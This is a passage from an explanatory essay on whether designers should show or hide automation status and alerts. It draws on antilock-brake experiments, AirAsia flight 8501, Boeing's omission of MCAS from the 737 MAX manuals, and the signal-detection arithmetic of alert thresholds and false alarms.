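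The experiment was too small to rule out drivers occasionally releasing the brake. About 76 drivers activated the antilock system, 28 of them with heavy feedback. If none of those 28 released it, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also tested only a single emergency lasting a few seconds, and some drivers may not have noticed the pedal vibrating. Most participants said afterwards that the antilock system had not come on, and the researchers suspected that many did not know what to look for. A long slide down an icy hill would give a driver more time to feel the vibration and react badly to it.

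Half the drivers with antilock brakes had watched a short video explaining them, taken from one that a carmaker produced for buyers. These drivers crashed no less often than the others. On the dry surface, 39% of the instructed drivers crashed, compared with 36% of the others. On the wet surface, 67% and 50% crashed, a difference that chance could easily produce with 18 people in each group. The video may have improved technique, since instructed drivers stayed on the brake for 2.46 seconds on dry asphalt, compared with 1.93 for the others. Braking time showed no such difference on the wet surface, where almost everyone activated the system.

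Practice looked more promising. Before the dry test, half the drivers practised by making three runs at a traffic cone on a slippery surface, braking and steering to avoid it. Among drivers with antilock brakes, 31% of those who had practised later hit the foam car, compared with 44% of those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the expected direction, since people who have felt the pedal shake while the car stops safely have less reason to fear it.

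The track tests did not reproduce the run-off-road problem. Nearly all the drivers braked and steered, some violently, but only two cars left the road completely. Both had antilock brakes, but the researchers could not attribute either departure to the brakes.

The problem also faded in later crash data. According to Mazzae and colleagues, NHTSA's 1998 analysis found that antilock brakes were associated with fewer frontal impacts with fixed objects. Hertz's 2000 analysis found apparent benefits in run-off-road crashes generally. Side impacts were still an exception, and fatal rollovers of light trucks and vans had increased significantly. Hertz's study covered newer vehicles and newer antilock systems, so it cannot show whether better hardware, gentler pedals or more experienced drivers caused the improvement.

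### How carmakers changed the brakes

Many systems that came after the survey had gentler pedal feedback, which partly hides the system's activation and has a small drawback. A driver who feels the pedal pulsate at a quiet junction on a frosty morning learns that the road is slippery before reaching a faster road. Gentler feedback keeps some of that information, but the track results give little reason to expect that softening the feedback will prevent many crashes.

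Brake assist compensates for drivers who press the brake too softly, a weakness researchers have observed. In a 1995 study reviewed by Mazzae and colleagues, Prynne and Martin of Lucas Industries propelled life-size painted figures of children into the path of 77 drivers, 66 of whom paused partway through pressing the brake. In NHTSA's dry-surface tests, only 32% of drivers with antilock brakes pressed hard enough to activate them. Brake assist detects when drivers press the pedal suddenly and raises the braking force to the maximum, typically until they release the pedal. This makes a hesitant press less dangerous, even if the driver doesn't understand how the system works.

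Carmakers also tried to explain the brakes to buyers. Most drivers in the survey had learned about their brakes when they bought the car, but many disliked the idea of long or compulsory instruction sessions. The researchers thought better printed or video material would be more acceptable. But their track results suggest that a few minutes of hard braking in an empty car park would teach drivers more.

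Antilock brakes are therefore weaker evidence for hiding automation status than they first appear. In terms of the net-benefit formula, the message is nearly always accurate, and the extra harmful overrides it causes are too few for the best experiment to detect. The survey shows that people may badly misread a signal, but a designer who relied on it alone would have overestimated how often they act on that misreading.

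### Four cautions on AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya, Indonesia, to Singapore crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes how a minor fault and the crew's response to it led to the crash.

The fault was in the rudder travel limiter. The rudder, a movable surface on the tail, swings the nose left or right. At high speed a large rudder movement could overload the aircraft's structure, so the limiter reduces how far the rudder can move as speed rises. Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter. They also steady the aircraft against swaying, trim the rudder, detect dangerous changes in the wind and help keep the aircraft within safe speeds and angles. If both computers lose the limiter function, the limit stays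 locked at its last value, which creates no immediate danger in level cruise.

Each time the limiter failed completely, a chime sounded, an amber light came on, and a screen showed the fault and a short procedure for responding to it. The procedure was to turn the first computer off and on with its button, then do the same with the second. The autopilot stays on because one computer takes over while the other restarts.

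| Time since first caution | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | First caution; the drill restores the limiter |
| 8:22 | Second caution; the drill works again |
| 12:31 | Third caution; the drill works again |
| 14:26 | Fourth caution; the crew does something different |
| 15:18 | The first computer loses power |
| 15:34 | The second computer loses power; the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect |
| 16:07 | The stall warning sounds, and from 16:13 it continues to the end |
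| 19:25 | The recording ends |

The gaps between cautions shrank from about eight minutes to four to two. The crew was also steering around storms, asking for a higher altitude and talking to air traffic control. It must have seemed hardly worthwhile to them to repeat a drill that worked for only two minutes.

KNKT inferred that someone then cut power to the computers by pulling their circuit breakers. The flight data after the fourth caution matched a pattern from three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the same breakers on the ground.

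The captain had been in the cockpit on that occasion. The same caution had appeared before departure, and an engineer had cleared it by resetting the breakers, following the maintenance manual. The captain asked whether he could do this himself if the problem came back. According to the report, the engineer replied that he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the screen. The fault soon returned, and when the drill didn't clear it, the captain asked about pulling a breaker. The engineer saw the other pilot leave his seat, and someone reset the breaker, but the fault remained. Engineers then replaced one of the computers, and the aircraft flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without further trouble.

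The captain therefore had reason to see the breakers as a stronger version of the drill. Pulling them was harmless on the ground, but in flight, pulling them and pushing them back in did not restore the computers, because a pilot also had to press each computer's button off and on. Power returned to the first computer after about 11 seconds, but the flight data show no sign that it started working again. When the second lost power five seconds later, neither computer was working.

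### How the crew lost control

The interruption moved the rudder two degrees to the left, and nothing corrected it because both computers were out of action. The aircraft rolled 54 degrees to the left. Nobody moved a control stick for nine seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The A320's flight controls had also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, computers limit how steeply the aircraft can climb or bank, and they keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls, where the airflow separates and the wing loses much of its lift. A pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. Alternate law removes these protections. As one sign of the change, amber crosses replaced green marks on the pilots' main displays. In Woods and Sarter's terms, this information was available but hardly observable, because a pilot in a steep roll has little attention for the colour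 of small symbols.

The first officer, who was flying, pulled the stick back for most of the rest of the flight. The aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute and slowed to as little as 55 knots. The captain called out "pull down", which was contradictory because pulling the stick back raises the nose. He also moved his own stick, and an A320 adds the two pilots' inputs unless one of them presses a button to take priority. The aircraft reached 38,500 feet, stalled and fell at an average of about 12,000 feet a minute. The stall warning sounded almost continuously to the end.

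Neither pilot had been trained on the A320 to recover from such extreme attitudes. The airline had an approved course but had not introduced it for this type, partly because the manufacturer's training manual did not require it. According to the manual, the flight controls "eliminate the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained on protected Airbus aircraft". The reset removed that protection. The caution may have prompted the crew to pull the circuit breakers, but the aircraft could still be flown without its autopilot, and with suitable training the crew might have saved it after the override.

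### Whether hiding the caution would have helped

There is a good argument for hiding the fourth caution. The pilots could not repair the limiter in flight, they had already followed the procedure three times, and the aircraft could continue safely without the limiter. The fourth chime gave them almost no useful information and renewed the pressure to act. If it had not sounded, they would probably have left the circuit breakers alone.

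The A320 already had an emergency cancel button that let pilots hide a caution for the rest of the flight. The button left a note on the status page, and the crew could bring the caution back. When KNKT tried the button in a simulator, it prevented distraction from a repetitive fault. But the operating manual reserved the button for spurious cautions, and the caution on flight 8501 was genuine. Crews who followed the manual therefore had no approved way to silence a genuine caution that they could do nothing more about.

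Yet repetition alone had not provoked a harmful override before. Nine days earlier, the limiter failed 22 times on two flights by the same aircraft, and the crews followed the drill every time and landed safely. One important difference on flight 8501 was that its captain had seen an engineer use the breakers. The earlier flights had more cautions, so a designer could not have judged the danger from the number of cautions alone.

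Hiding the caution from the start would also have done harm. The crew needed to know that the rudder might not have its usual limit, because a large pedal movement at high speed could damage the aircraft. Pilots' reports were also one of the main ways engineers learned about the fault, and engineers already had too little information. The airline's defect system recorded the 22 failures as a single event. An engineer tested the rudder limiter, found nothing wrong and closed the entry.

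Repairing the fault would have removed the need to decide whether to hide it from the pilots. Maintenance records for 2014 list 23 limiter problems on this aircraft, which became more frequent towards the end of the year. After the crash, investigators found cracked solder on both channels of the limiter's electronics. Such cracks can break a connection intermittently, so a reset often cleared the symptom and the system then passed its test. A workshop found no fault in the computer that engineers replaced on 25 December.

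An engineer who saw a count of every failure, including those that pilots had cleared, would have had a much better reason to suspect the limiter unit. The airline's sister company in Malaysia received fault reports automatically from aircraft in flight, while staff at the Indonesian airline collected them by hand. The Malaysian company also let engineers depart from the manual's sequence when following it failed to fix a fault. Replacing the unit would probably have removed the fault for this flight. The replacement might eventually have failed too, since Airbus had already changed the unit's design and manufacture because of cracked solder, and this aircraft had the improved version.

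**Limiting repeated alerts** would have helped if the repair failed or came too late. After the second or third failure in a flight, the system could stop offering the reset and show one steady message: "Rudder limiter failed. Use rudder with care. No further reset." This mild form of alert inhibition would keep the failure on the screen but remove the chime and the prompt to reset. The designer would have to make sure that a different fault in the same computers could still trigger its own alert. The A320 already had separate messages for a failure of one computer or both, so this would not have required a new way to tell the faults apart.

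**A warning about the functions lost in a reset** would address the mistake that the crew appears to have made. The A320's quick reference handbook warned generally against resetting more than one computer at a time without instructions, and it required both pilots to "consider and fully understand the consequences" before touching a breaker in flight. It specifically prohibited pulling the breakers for the engine computers and the wing's slats and flaps, but not those for the flight augmentation computers.

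The general rule was sound, but it required pilots to work out the consequences themselves. A specific warning could have read: "In flight, pulling both breakers disconnects the autopilot and removes stall protection. Pushing them back in does not restore it." Pilots could learn this during training, and engineers could repeat it whenever a crew watched them reset a breaker. The captain's conversation three days before the crash was an ideal time to mention it, because he was on the ground and had just asked whether he could reset a breaker himself.

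## Whether to tell users that a function exists: the Boeing 737 MAX

The AirAsia captain knew that his aircraft had flight augmentation computers, even if he misjudged how it would behave without them. Most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the automatic function that pushed the noses of two MAX aircraft down until they crashed. Boeing had obtained permission to leave MCAS out of the crew manual in March 2016, over a year before the MAX carried its first passengers. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

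Much of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. They strongly criticized Boeing but quoted its emails and design documents at length and included its replies.

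### How MCAS could overpower a pilot

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The existing 737 sat too low to fit larger engines under its wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Adding thrust when the nose was high tended to raise it further. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the force should have changed smoothly.

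MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS could trim it without a command from them:

1. A vane on one side of the nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
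3. If a pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS could keep restarting for as long as the fault lasted. In FAA data since 2004, CNN found at least 216 reports of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

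Boeing originally limited MCAS to fast, unusual manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots had found poor handling near the stall at lower speeds, the company let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Investigators who tried the final version in a simulator found that after two uncorrected activations, the column was too heavy to move.

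An earlier MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, had much stronger safeguards. It took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. Any pilot instinctively pulls back when the nose drops unexpectedly, so a tanker pilot who had never heard of MCAS would probably have stopped it. MAX pilots had to recognise the problem and flip two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, so they had more need to know about the function than tanker pilots did.

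### How Boeing left MCAS out

Boeing's engineers first considered a warning light on the flight control panel that would come on if MCAS failed to activate, and a design memo of 8 November 2012 included a mock-up of it. Boeing later dropped the light. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of the company's commercial aircraft division, testified that Boeing had combined it with the failure light for Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically.

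The MCAS light would probably have stayed off in both crashes, because MCAS did activate, responding as programmed to a false reading. But pilots would have learned from a label on the panel that something called MCAS existed, and they would have had a reason to ask what it did.

In May 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the function. They wrote in the company's compliance database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since a new name meant changes to manuals and training. They considered dropping the name MCAS. According to an email that June, they decided to use the name internally but describe the function externally as an addition to Speed Trim, because emphasising its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group got agreement to the plan from an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification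 work on the FAA's behalf.

A year later, employees discussed how to alert pilots if MCAS failed. An email summarising their May 2014 meeting rated such a failure as minor if the cockpit showed an alert and major if it didn't. But its author wondered whether they could leave the alert out: "after all, what would the crew do?"

It is useful to ask what users could do with any status message. For MCAS, the ratings implied part of the answer, because the failure was rated less serious if pilots were told about it. Presumably a crew that knew MCAS was out of action could stay further away from a stall. The author also suggested using the existing Speed Trim light, but noted that Speed Trim was "not all that reliable". If Speed Trim often failed, pilots would have learned little about MCAS from a light that the two functions shared.

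The last decision was to remove MCAS from the manual. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could delete it from the crew manual and training material. Forkner wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. He meant that pilots would not notice it, which is almost the opposite of what transparency means for a display. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed.

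The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. But the timing shows why permission to hide a function should lapse when the function changes. The FAA had agreed that Boeing could omit a weaker version of MCAS that would rarely operate, and nobody asked the agency to reconsider once MCAS could act at ordinary speeds.

### Whom Boeing told

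Boeing rejects the accusation that it concealed MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, its counsel wrote that employees had "repeatedly disclosed the existence of MCAS" to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators. In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page training presentation with two slides on MCAS. The slides explained that it would push the nose down by itself, but they described the version before the redesign.

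Little of this information reached the pilots. The pilots' unions at American Airlines and Southwest say their members learned about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. Telling an airline about a function does little for its pilots if the manufacturer then removes mention of it from the documents the airline gives them.

The FAA did not fully understand MCAS either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found that Boeing had passed information about MCAS in fragments to groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document about an unusual design question. The issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The MAX had 88 issue papers,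 but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

Even the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Other engineers had noticed both problems. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another thought the repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting it could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as happened in both crashes.

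If more people inside and outside Boeing had known about MCAS, they might have found these mistakes before any pilot needed the information. For example, an instructor writing a lesson on MCAS would have had to find out how it behaved with a faulty sensor.

### The reasons for silence

Boeing's main public defence was that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of its systems. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told the committee that Boeing tried not to add "more information than what is useful for the pilots". Soon after the Lion Air crash, a senior Boeing official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had not wanted to inundate average pilots with information.

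This concern is reasonable in general, but MCAS could move a major control surface without a pilot's command, and pilots had to act quickly if it did so wrongly. Few functions seem more important to include in the manual.

Boeing also said MCAS was an extension of Speed Trim. The committee acknowledged that this was technically correct, but pilots need to distinguish functions by what they do, not by which software contains them. KNKT, which also investigated the Lion Air crash, noted that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. Grouping the two could therefore have made a dangerous movement look like a familiar, harmless one.

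The internal records point to another motive, the cost of training. The FAA divides the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft into five levels:

| Level | What pilots must do |
|---|---|
| A | Read about the differences, for example in a bulletin, with no check afterwards |
| B | Take a lecture or computer course, followed by a test |
| C and D | Complete progressively more demanding training |
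| E | Train in a full flight simulator or the aircraft |

Boeing aimed to keep the MAX at Level B training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. In May 2013, shortly before the meeting about what to call MCAS, Teal listed the risks to that goal in an email to senior managers. One was an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. Missing the goal could also cost Boeing a great deal of money, because its contract with Southwest obliged it to cut the price of each MAX by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

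These motives do not prove that anyone at Boeing thought the omission was dangerous. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had intended to deceive or had shown poor judgement. But a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of how much its users need to know, and Boeing would have had to pay much of the cost of disclosure, while most of the risk of leaving the function out fell on pilots and passengers.

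Boeing's reasons for the omission did not include a risk that pilots who knew about MCAS would override it when it was working properly, so the omission lacks the main justification for hiding automation status. Some pilots might have switched off the electric trim unnecessarily, but they could still have trimmed by hand. In the net-benefit formula, L was fairly small and G included the loss of an aircraft. A few minutes of reading would have been worthwhile even if it saved only a tiny fraction of crews with a faulty sensor. Whether to require simulator training was less obvious because it costs much more.

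### Whether the existing checklist was enough

The best argument for not telling pilots about MCAS was that they did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving. They already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which is when the electric trim motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its travel, and following that checklist would also stop MCAS. Similarly, drivers don't need to know which component has jammed the accelerator if putting the car in neutral works in every case.

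For this to work, crews had to recognise the symptom and respond in time. Boeing assumed they would do so within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance on runaway stabilisers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents could take much longer.

Boeing had its own evidence from a simulator test, which an engineer described in an email to colleagues on 1 November 2012. The stabiliser ran away during a steep turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure that would probably kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft.

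Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews would be slow. If one of two is slow, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The test also involved an unusual manoeuvre, unlike either crash. This uncertainty was a reason to test more crews, which Boeing could have done safely in a simulator.

The engineer also asked whether "pilot training/knowledge" of MCAS would make responses quick enough, or whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic because some pilots would not recognise it. Boeing rated it one step lower, as hazardous, assuming that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked together. Pilots did have general training on runaway stabilisers, so Boeing could argue that they met the training condition without being told about MCAS. But removing MCAS from the manual deprived pilots of knowledge that Boeing's own engineer had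 thought might affect the rating.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing to share them.

### What the crews faced

Boeing had tested the stabiliser's movement in isolation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the company had not examined the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor falsely indicated a stall, so the stick shaker began rattling the control column. The airspeed and altitude displays were also wrong. The crew had to decide which problem to deal with first, and the stabiliser's movement did not look much like an ordinary runaway, because MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch. This could suggest that the trim was still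 under control.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The crew had far longer than four or even ten seconds to respond, but they kept correcting the effect without finding its cause. A designer who timed only the first response could easily miss this problem.

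The previous day, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. After MCAS had activated several times, they used the cutout switches, although they did not know about MCAS. This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's argument, since it shows that the checklist could work. But a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the NTSB found that neither this crew nor the two that crashed had responded as Boeing assumed.

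The crew that landed reported the faulty displays to the engineers but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Pilots who knew about MCAS might have recognised that the aircraft had a dangerous fault, and engineers would have had a better chance of finding it before the next flight.

MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that KNKT identified nine contributing factors and criticised the training, the maintenance and the cooperation between the pilots. These weaknesses do little to excuse Boeing, because designers should expect some crews to be poorly trained and some aircraft to be poorly maintained. The NTSB noted that industry experts generally agree that a system should limit the consequences of human error.

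After the crash, Boeing was slow to explain MCAS. On 6 November 2018 it sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Boeing and the FAA both told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. As late as January 2019, it maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training manuals were still valid.

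The Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later provides a rough test of whether limited disclosure was enough. By then, MCAS was public knowledge, and pilots had written instructions for responding to it. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but they could not trim the aircraft by hand, probably because it was flying so fast that the air held the stabiliser in place. They apparently turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

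Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions had contributed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted the report to list the airline's failure to prepare its crews for the procedure as a contributing factor. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says that some of those involved thought pilot performance had contributed more than the design.

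If the NTSB is right, the airline deserves more of the blame, but the argument for relying on the old checklist is weaker. Crews that had received a bulletin about this fault were still not ready for it, so it was unrealistic to expect more from crews that had received nothing. A useful warning would have told pilots how to distinguish MCAS from Speed Trim, to restore the trim before using the cutout switches, and to keep the speed down. Pilots would also have needed to practise this in a simulator, because instructions are much harder to remember while the column is shaking than to understand at a desk.

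### The AOA Disagree alert

Most MAX aircraft also lacked a working warning that Boeing had intended to include. The AOA Disagree alert appears on the main flight display when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on new 737s since 2006, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack dial, which fewer than 20% of the aircraft had.

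The cause was a software error. In November 2014, Boeing told its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should work without the optional dial. Early versions of the software met this requirement. Boeing then noticed that the alert could appear when one sensor was providing no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. This also stopped the alert from ever appearing on aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the fix and confirmed that it solved the original problem, but did not notice the new one.

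Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It decided not to repair the alert until 2020, when it planned to introduce the larger MAX 10, and an authorised representative consented. Employees prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that pictured and described the working alert. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

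Boeing said that the delay was appropriate because the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe, and that its senior leaders did not know about the problem until after the crash. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the alert. But because the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, it had to work on every MAX Boeing produced.

Even if the alert was not essential, its absence was misleading because the manual described it. A pilot who had read about the alert and did not see it could reasonably conclude that the sensors agreed. If Boeing had sent the notice, which would have cost almost nothing, pilots would have known not to draw that conclusion.

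A working alert might not have saved flight 610 once it was in the air. The crew already had several warnings, and "AOA Disagree" would not have shown them that MCAS was relying on one of the sensors. The alert would have been more useful on the previous flight. KNKT found that it could have alerted that crew, and then the engineers, to the faulty sensor. The workshop that refurbished the sensor and the engineers who installed it also missed chances to find that it was out of calibration.

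According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, KNKT recommended that Boeing and the FAA ensure aircraft are delivered with their intended functions. A designer can apply this to any status message by checking after each software update that the message appears when it should on every version of the product.

### What changed after the crashes

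Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made its software more like the earlier tanker's.

| | MAX before the crashes | MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Both; MCAS switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Activation | Repeated while the reading stays high | Once each time the angle becomes too high |
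| Pilot's control | Trim switch gives temporary relief; cutout switches stop it | Pulling the column is always enough to overcome it |

These changes matter more than any message because they make a false activation less likely and much easier to survive. But the FAA also required disclosure. The manuals now describe MCAS, the AOA Disagree alert works on every aircraft, and pilots must complete simulator training before flying the MAX. Hamilton told the committee that after the crashes Boeing understood that "pilots do want more information".

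In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew, and to explain how that system can fail. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, so the duty to explain failures is the more important part. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the law also added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how people interact with the aircraft.

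The law also required new aircraft designs to have a modern crew-alerting system by December 2022. Boeing had not yet obtained approval for the small MAX 7 or the large MAX 10. According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress waived the deadline for both and in return required safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists two improvements: an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The enhanced system includes a synthetic sensor, which provides a check on the vanes by estimating the angle from other flight data. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) says that this system will "inhibit erroneous warnings" and make confusing cockpit signals less common.

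The response to the MAX crashes included hiding some messages as well as disclosing more. On the Lion Air flight, the stick shaker added to the crew's distractions by warning of a stall that was not happening. When European regulators cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, they explicitly allowed crews to stop a stick shaker that had activated in error.

Silencing a stall warning is dangerous if the warning is true, as it was on AirAsia flight 8501, and a frightened crew may decide too quickly that it is false. The synthetic sensor should reduce this risk by giving the aircraft a third estimate when the two vanes disagree. Without that estimate, pilots would have less evidence about which sensor to trust, so a shut-off switch would be harder to justify.

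The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. The second approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, the FAA cannot issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the improvements, and from October 2029 nobody may operate one without them. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Until airlines install them, many crews will still fly without the synthetic sensor or the new means of silencing a false stall warning.

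## Setting alert thresholds so that users still respond

Adding a sensor, as on the 737 MAX, is one way to reduce false alarms. Another is to raise the alert's threshold, so that the system issues the alert only on stronger evidence. The system then also misses more hazards. The best threshold depends partly on the users, because detecting a hazard does little good if they have learned to ignore the alert.

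### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A machine that seals jars of baby food might leave one jar in 1,000 with a faulty seal. If a sensor alerts a worker to 99% of the faulty jars but also flags 1% of the good ones, then in a batch of 100,000 it will flag 99 of the 100 faulty jars and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alerts will be true.

The sensor is accurate, but good jars are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the faulty ones. The general rule is

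**odds that an alert is true = [b / (1 − b)] × (h / f)**

where b is the base rate (the share of cases in which the hazard is present), h the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. For the jars, this is 1/999 × 0.99/0.01 ≈ 0.1, or one true alert for every ten false ones. The problem is common. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

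Suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the sensor detects 95% of the faulty seals and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of the good ones.

| Per 100,000 jars | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty jars detected | 99 | 95 |
| Faulty jars missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 49% |
| Chance that a jar is faulty if there is no alert | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

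The sensor tells the jars apart about equally well at both settings. In signal detection theory, the usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The value of d′ is about 4.7 in both columns.

The strict setting avoids 899 false alarms but misses four more faulty jars, which is about 225 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If the worker checked every flagged jar, the lenient setting would be better whenever missing a faulty jar was worse than making 225 unnecessary checks, as is probably the case for baby food.

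But the worker may not check every flagged jar. If the worker responds to 80% of alerts at the lenient setting and 95% at the strict one, the company catches 79 faulty jars with the lenient setting and 90 with the strict one. The lenient setting catches more only if its response rate is above 96% (95/99) of the strict setting's rate. A designer needs to know how much people's responses change as false alarms become more common.

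### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished between compliance, acting when there is an alert, and reliance, not acting when there is none. A worker complies by removing a jar when the sensor flags it, and relies on the sensor by letting the other jars pass without inspecting them. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance, because the worker learns that alerts are often wrong, and misses to weaken reliance, because the worker can no longer assume that an unflagged jar is good.

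Experiments only partly support this division. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for problems. When the aid was right 60% of the time and all its errors were misses, people relied on it less. When all its errors were false alarms, people both complied with it less and relied on it less, and they did worse at the tracking task than people who had no aid. Perhaps false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the whole system is poor.

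Misses may reduce users' trust more than false alarms do, but the evidence is mixed. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that blind compliance (acting on an alert without checking it) fell by about 25% when the share of true alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance (trusting silence without checking) fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. But when Schuler pooled results from 22 studies, blind compliance rose by 0.74 points for each percentage point by which alerts became more trustworthy, and blind reliance rose by 0.89 points for each percentage point by which silences did. That difference could easily be due to chance.

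Some researchers have concluded that designers should accept more false alarms to avoid misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, tested student pilots who had to watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing another task. The pilots did better at both tasks when the alerting system gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common.

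This is a good reason not to aim for equal numbers, but it doesn't justify the lenient jar sensor, which gives 999 false alarms for each miss. Even the strict setting gives 20 per miss. Experimenters usually make hazards much more common than they are in real life, because otherwise participants would spend hours waiting for one, so their results are weak evidence about systems in which nearly all alerts are false.

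### The cry-wolf effect

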